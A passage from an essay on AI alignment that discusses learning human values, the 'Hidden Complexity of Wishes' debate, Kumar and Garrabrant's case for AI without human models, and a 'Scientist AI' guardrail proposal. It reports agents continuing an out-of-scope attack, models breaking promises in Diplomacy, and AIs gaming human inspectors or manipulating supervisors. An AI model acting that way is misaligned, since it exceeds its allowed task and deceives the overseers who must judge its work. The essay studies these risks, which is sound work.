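where *R*(*a*) is how much the person values the action and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. Only the product of β and *R* affects her behaviour. A person with β = 2 who values a move at 1 chooses exactly like one with β = −2 who values it at −1, and who therefore reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The machine could learn more by watching the mother play at her chess club. Asking her would be quicker, as long as her daughter was out of the room.

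Behaviour also provides little evidence about situations that nobody has faced. No one has had to decide whether a machine may take apart the planet Mercury to build computers, but people can discuss it, and their books describe many imaginary cases. LaCroix added that learning from language is faster than learning from behaviour, which matters when waiting for enough examples would be too dangerous.

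But behaviour is enough for some purposes. The agents that practised with an imitation of human cooks learned to work with people without exchanging a word, and LaCroix accepted that simple signals can align simple goals. Feedback can also convey some of what a user would otherwise have to explain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended, with an agent's discovery of a bug in its simulator that it can exploit. Both are surprising ways to get a good result, but only the first fits what the user intended. A user could approve the move with one button and reject the exploit with another, but the agent still wouldn't know what was wrong with the exploit and might look for a similar one. Near the end of his paper, LaCroix described language as a highly effective means of passing on information,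 "if not necessary", and these examples support that weaker claim better than his main one.

### What language models show about following intent

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* says that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." One commenter wrote that the essay had not aged well. He pointed out that even early instruction-following models usually did what people meant, at least when they could do it by producing text, because they had learned common sense from human writing. Anyone who asks a chatbot for help with the essay's example, getting their mother out of a burning building, will probably get sensible advice. The early models did what people meant without sharing their morality, since they also followed immoral instructions.

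In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky said his point was how much information human values contain, and therefore how much somebody would have to get into a superintelligence's goals. He objected that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to understand or predict. He said that if he had been writing about what AIs can't do, he would have used an AI as his example instead of the Outcome Pump, which isn't one. In the discussion, he illustrated the amount of information with an invented figure of 13,333 yes-or-no answers. A superintelligence would know all the answers, but knowing them wouldn't make it act on them.

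His critics replied that he had missed half of their evidence, which was that language models usually do what people mean by an instruction as well as understanding it. One critic added that it had once seemed an AI would understand human values only when it was capable enough to be deadly if it didn't care about them. Because that understanding had come earlier, developers could now train a system to do what people mean while it was still too weak to be deadly. The critic accepted that training might instead produce a system that only pretended to care.

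Another critic asked how capable an AI would have to be before Yudkowsky expected trouble. For example, would it count against his view if a model could do remote jobs over several months as well as the best 1% of people, while following instructions as intended and letting people switch it off? The question is fair, because a theory that makes predictions only about systems far beyond today's can't be shown to be wrong until it may be too late to matter.

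Current models can understand an instruction and still fail to follow it, though such failures aren't conclusive evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Around 2023, one user asked ChatGPT every week for a poem that didn't rhyme. It kept producing rhymes, even though it could identify which words rhymed. An older, less capable model had no trouble with the request, so the problem seems to have come from later training rather than a lack of intelligence.

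More serious cases followed. In 2025, language models playing Diplomacy broke many of their promises. In 2026, many agents carried on with the Hugging Face attack after noting that it was outside their task, though one dropped a plan that another agent called manipulation. The agents apparently knew that both the attack and the manipulation were off limits, but knowing this didn't determine which rule they would follow.

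Yudkowsky and Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring describes these agents better than the Outcome Pump does. The Outcome Pump satisfied the wording of a wish because it had no idea what the user wanted, and none of these agents behaved that way. But the critics are right that models usually do what people ask. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the great majority of runs contained no unsanctioned actions. Even so, a failure rate that would be acceptable in an intern would be far too high for a system that could kill everyone in a single run.

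### Leaving people out of the machine

If a machine's knowledge of people makes it better at deceiving them, its makers could try to build it without that knowledge. Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (MIRI) argued for exploring this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human models" to mean anything in a system that represents how people think, behave or judge, including what people are likely to approve of.

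Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city, which people test on imaginary cities. If the designs look good in these tests, they are probably good if the AI knows nothing about people, but an AI that has learned what people approve of may have found a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who learns to pass an exam by studying past papers, so that a higher score becomes weaker and weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

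A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI learns to make bad designs attractive enough for inspectors to approve 80% of them, the chance falls to

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%.

The inspectors would be approving more designs than before, so they might think that the AI had improved.

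Leaving out human models wouldn't remove this problem entirely. If engineers keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the AI until its designs look right, they may end up with an AI whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant thought the pressure toward hidden mistakes would be weaker in this case, because it acts only when people inspect and rebuild the system, not throughout the system's own search for a design.

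They also worried about bugs. An error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving AI would make it avoid solving puzzles, but the same error in an AI that knew exactly what people wanted might make it give them whatever they most dreaded. An AI that knows how people make mistakes is also better able to hide its activities or manipulate its supervisors. Even an AI that correctly cared about people could cause problems, because others could threaten people to control it. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

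Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, included a version of this idea called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, to keep it from modelling people and so limit its ability to trick them. In another proposal, debate, two copies of an AI argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. Debate relies on language and on knowing what will convince the judge, and Hubinger considered it very uncertain whether honesty would be the winning strategy. He saw a similar risk in rewarding an AI for answers that help a person do better at a task, because it might learn to trick the person rather than explain itself clearly.

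Keeping an AI from modelling humans would take more than deleting novels from its training data. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. A transport system is built for people, so its timetable would show when they go to work and its seats would show roughly how big they are. Scientific papers are written in human languages, so an AI trained only on science would have to learn to read them or do without them. An AI that could search for information itself might also learn about people because that was useful, and it would have good reason to if it still depended on them. Its makers would therefore have to control what it could observe as well as what they trained it on.

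### What people would lose

The worst drawback is that people would struggle to tell such a machine what they wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that nobody knew how to turn a vague task into a correct formal one without a system that understands people. Formal goals often leave out things that people care about, which is how the man with the Outcome Pump lost his mother. If the machine ran into something its makers hadn't planned for, they could stop it with a button, but they couldn't explain why it had to stop or what it should do differently.

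An AI that hadn't learned human language couldn't warn people in words. If one running a chemical plant detected that a tank was about to burst, it would need an alarm that somebody had designed in advance for that fault. Negotiation would be almost impossible beyond a fixed menu of offers, which would rule out most of the contracts that Salib and Goldstein hoped would keep the peace. Engineers also couldn't read its reasoning. They might study its internal numbers, but METR's investigators had trouble understanding even agents that wrote mostly in English.

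A science-only AI that couldn't read would also be less useful. If Jilk is right, it would have to rediscover much of what people already know. That would make runaway self-improvement less likely, which is an advantage of the proposal, but it would also make companies less likely to build the machine. A science-only AI might be worth building for problems whose answers people can check without trusting it, such as mathematical proofs. It would be a poor choice for work that depends on what people want, like planning a hospital.

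Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider their arguments decisive. They thought it was important to use human models very well if using them was a good idea, and best to avoid them otherwise. They suggested that developers decide early whether to use them. For example, an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

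Developers have chosen to train today's leading AI systems on human text. Some narrower programs, such as AlphaZero, contain no human language, but their developers left it out because the programs didn't need it, not to prevent deception. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant said that practical work on building safe general-purpose AI without human models was neglected, and the success of language models has since given companies even less reason to pursue it.

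*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a safety plan based on a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without having goals of its own. It could not choose its output, which would always be its best estimate of a conditional probability, such as the chance that a bridge will collapse if a 40-tonne lorry crosses it. Its proposed uses include speeding up science and acting as a guardrail for other, possibly unsafe AIs. As a guardrail, it would have to judge whether another AI's actions were likely to harm people, and it could hardly do that without knowing a great deal about people. The plan therefore tries to make this knowledge safe by separating it from the desire and the ability to act on it. The system could still answer people's questions, but whoever received the answers would decide what to do with them.
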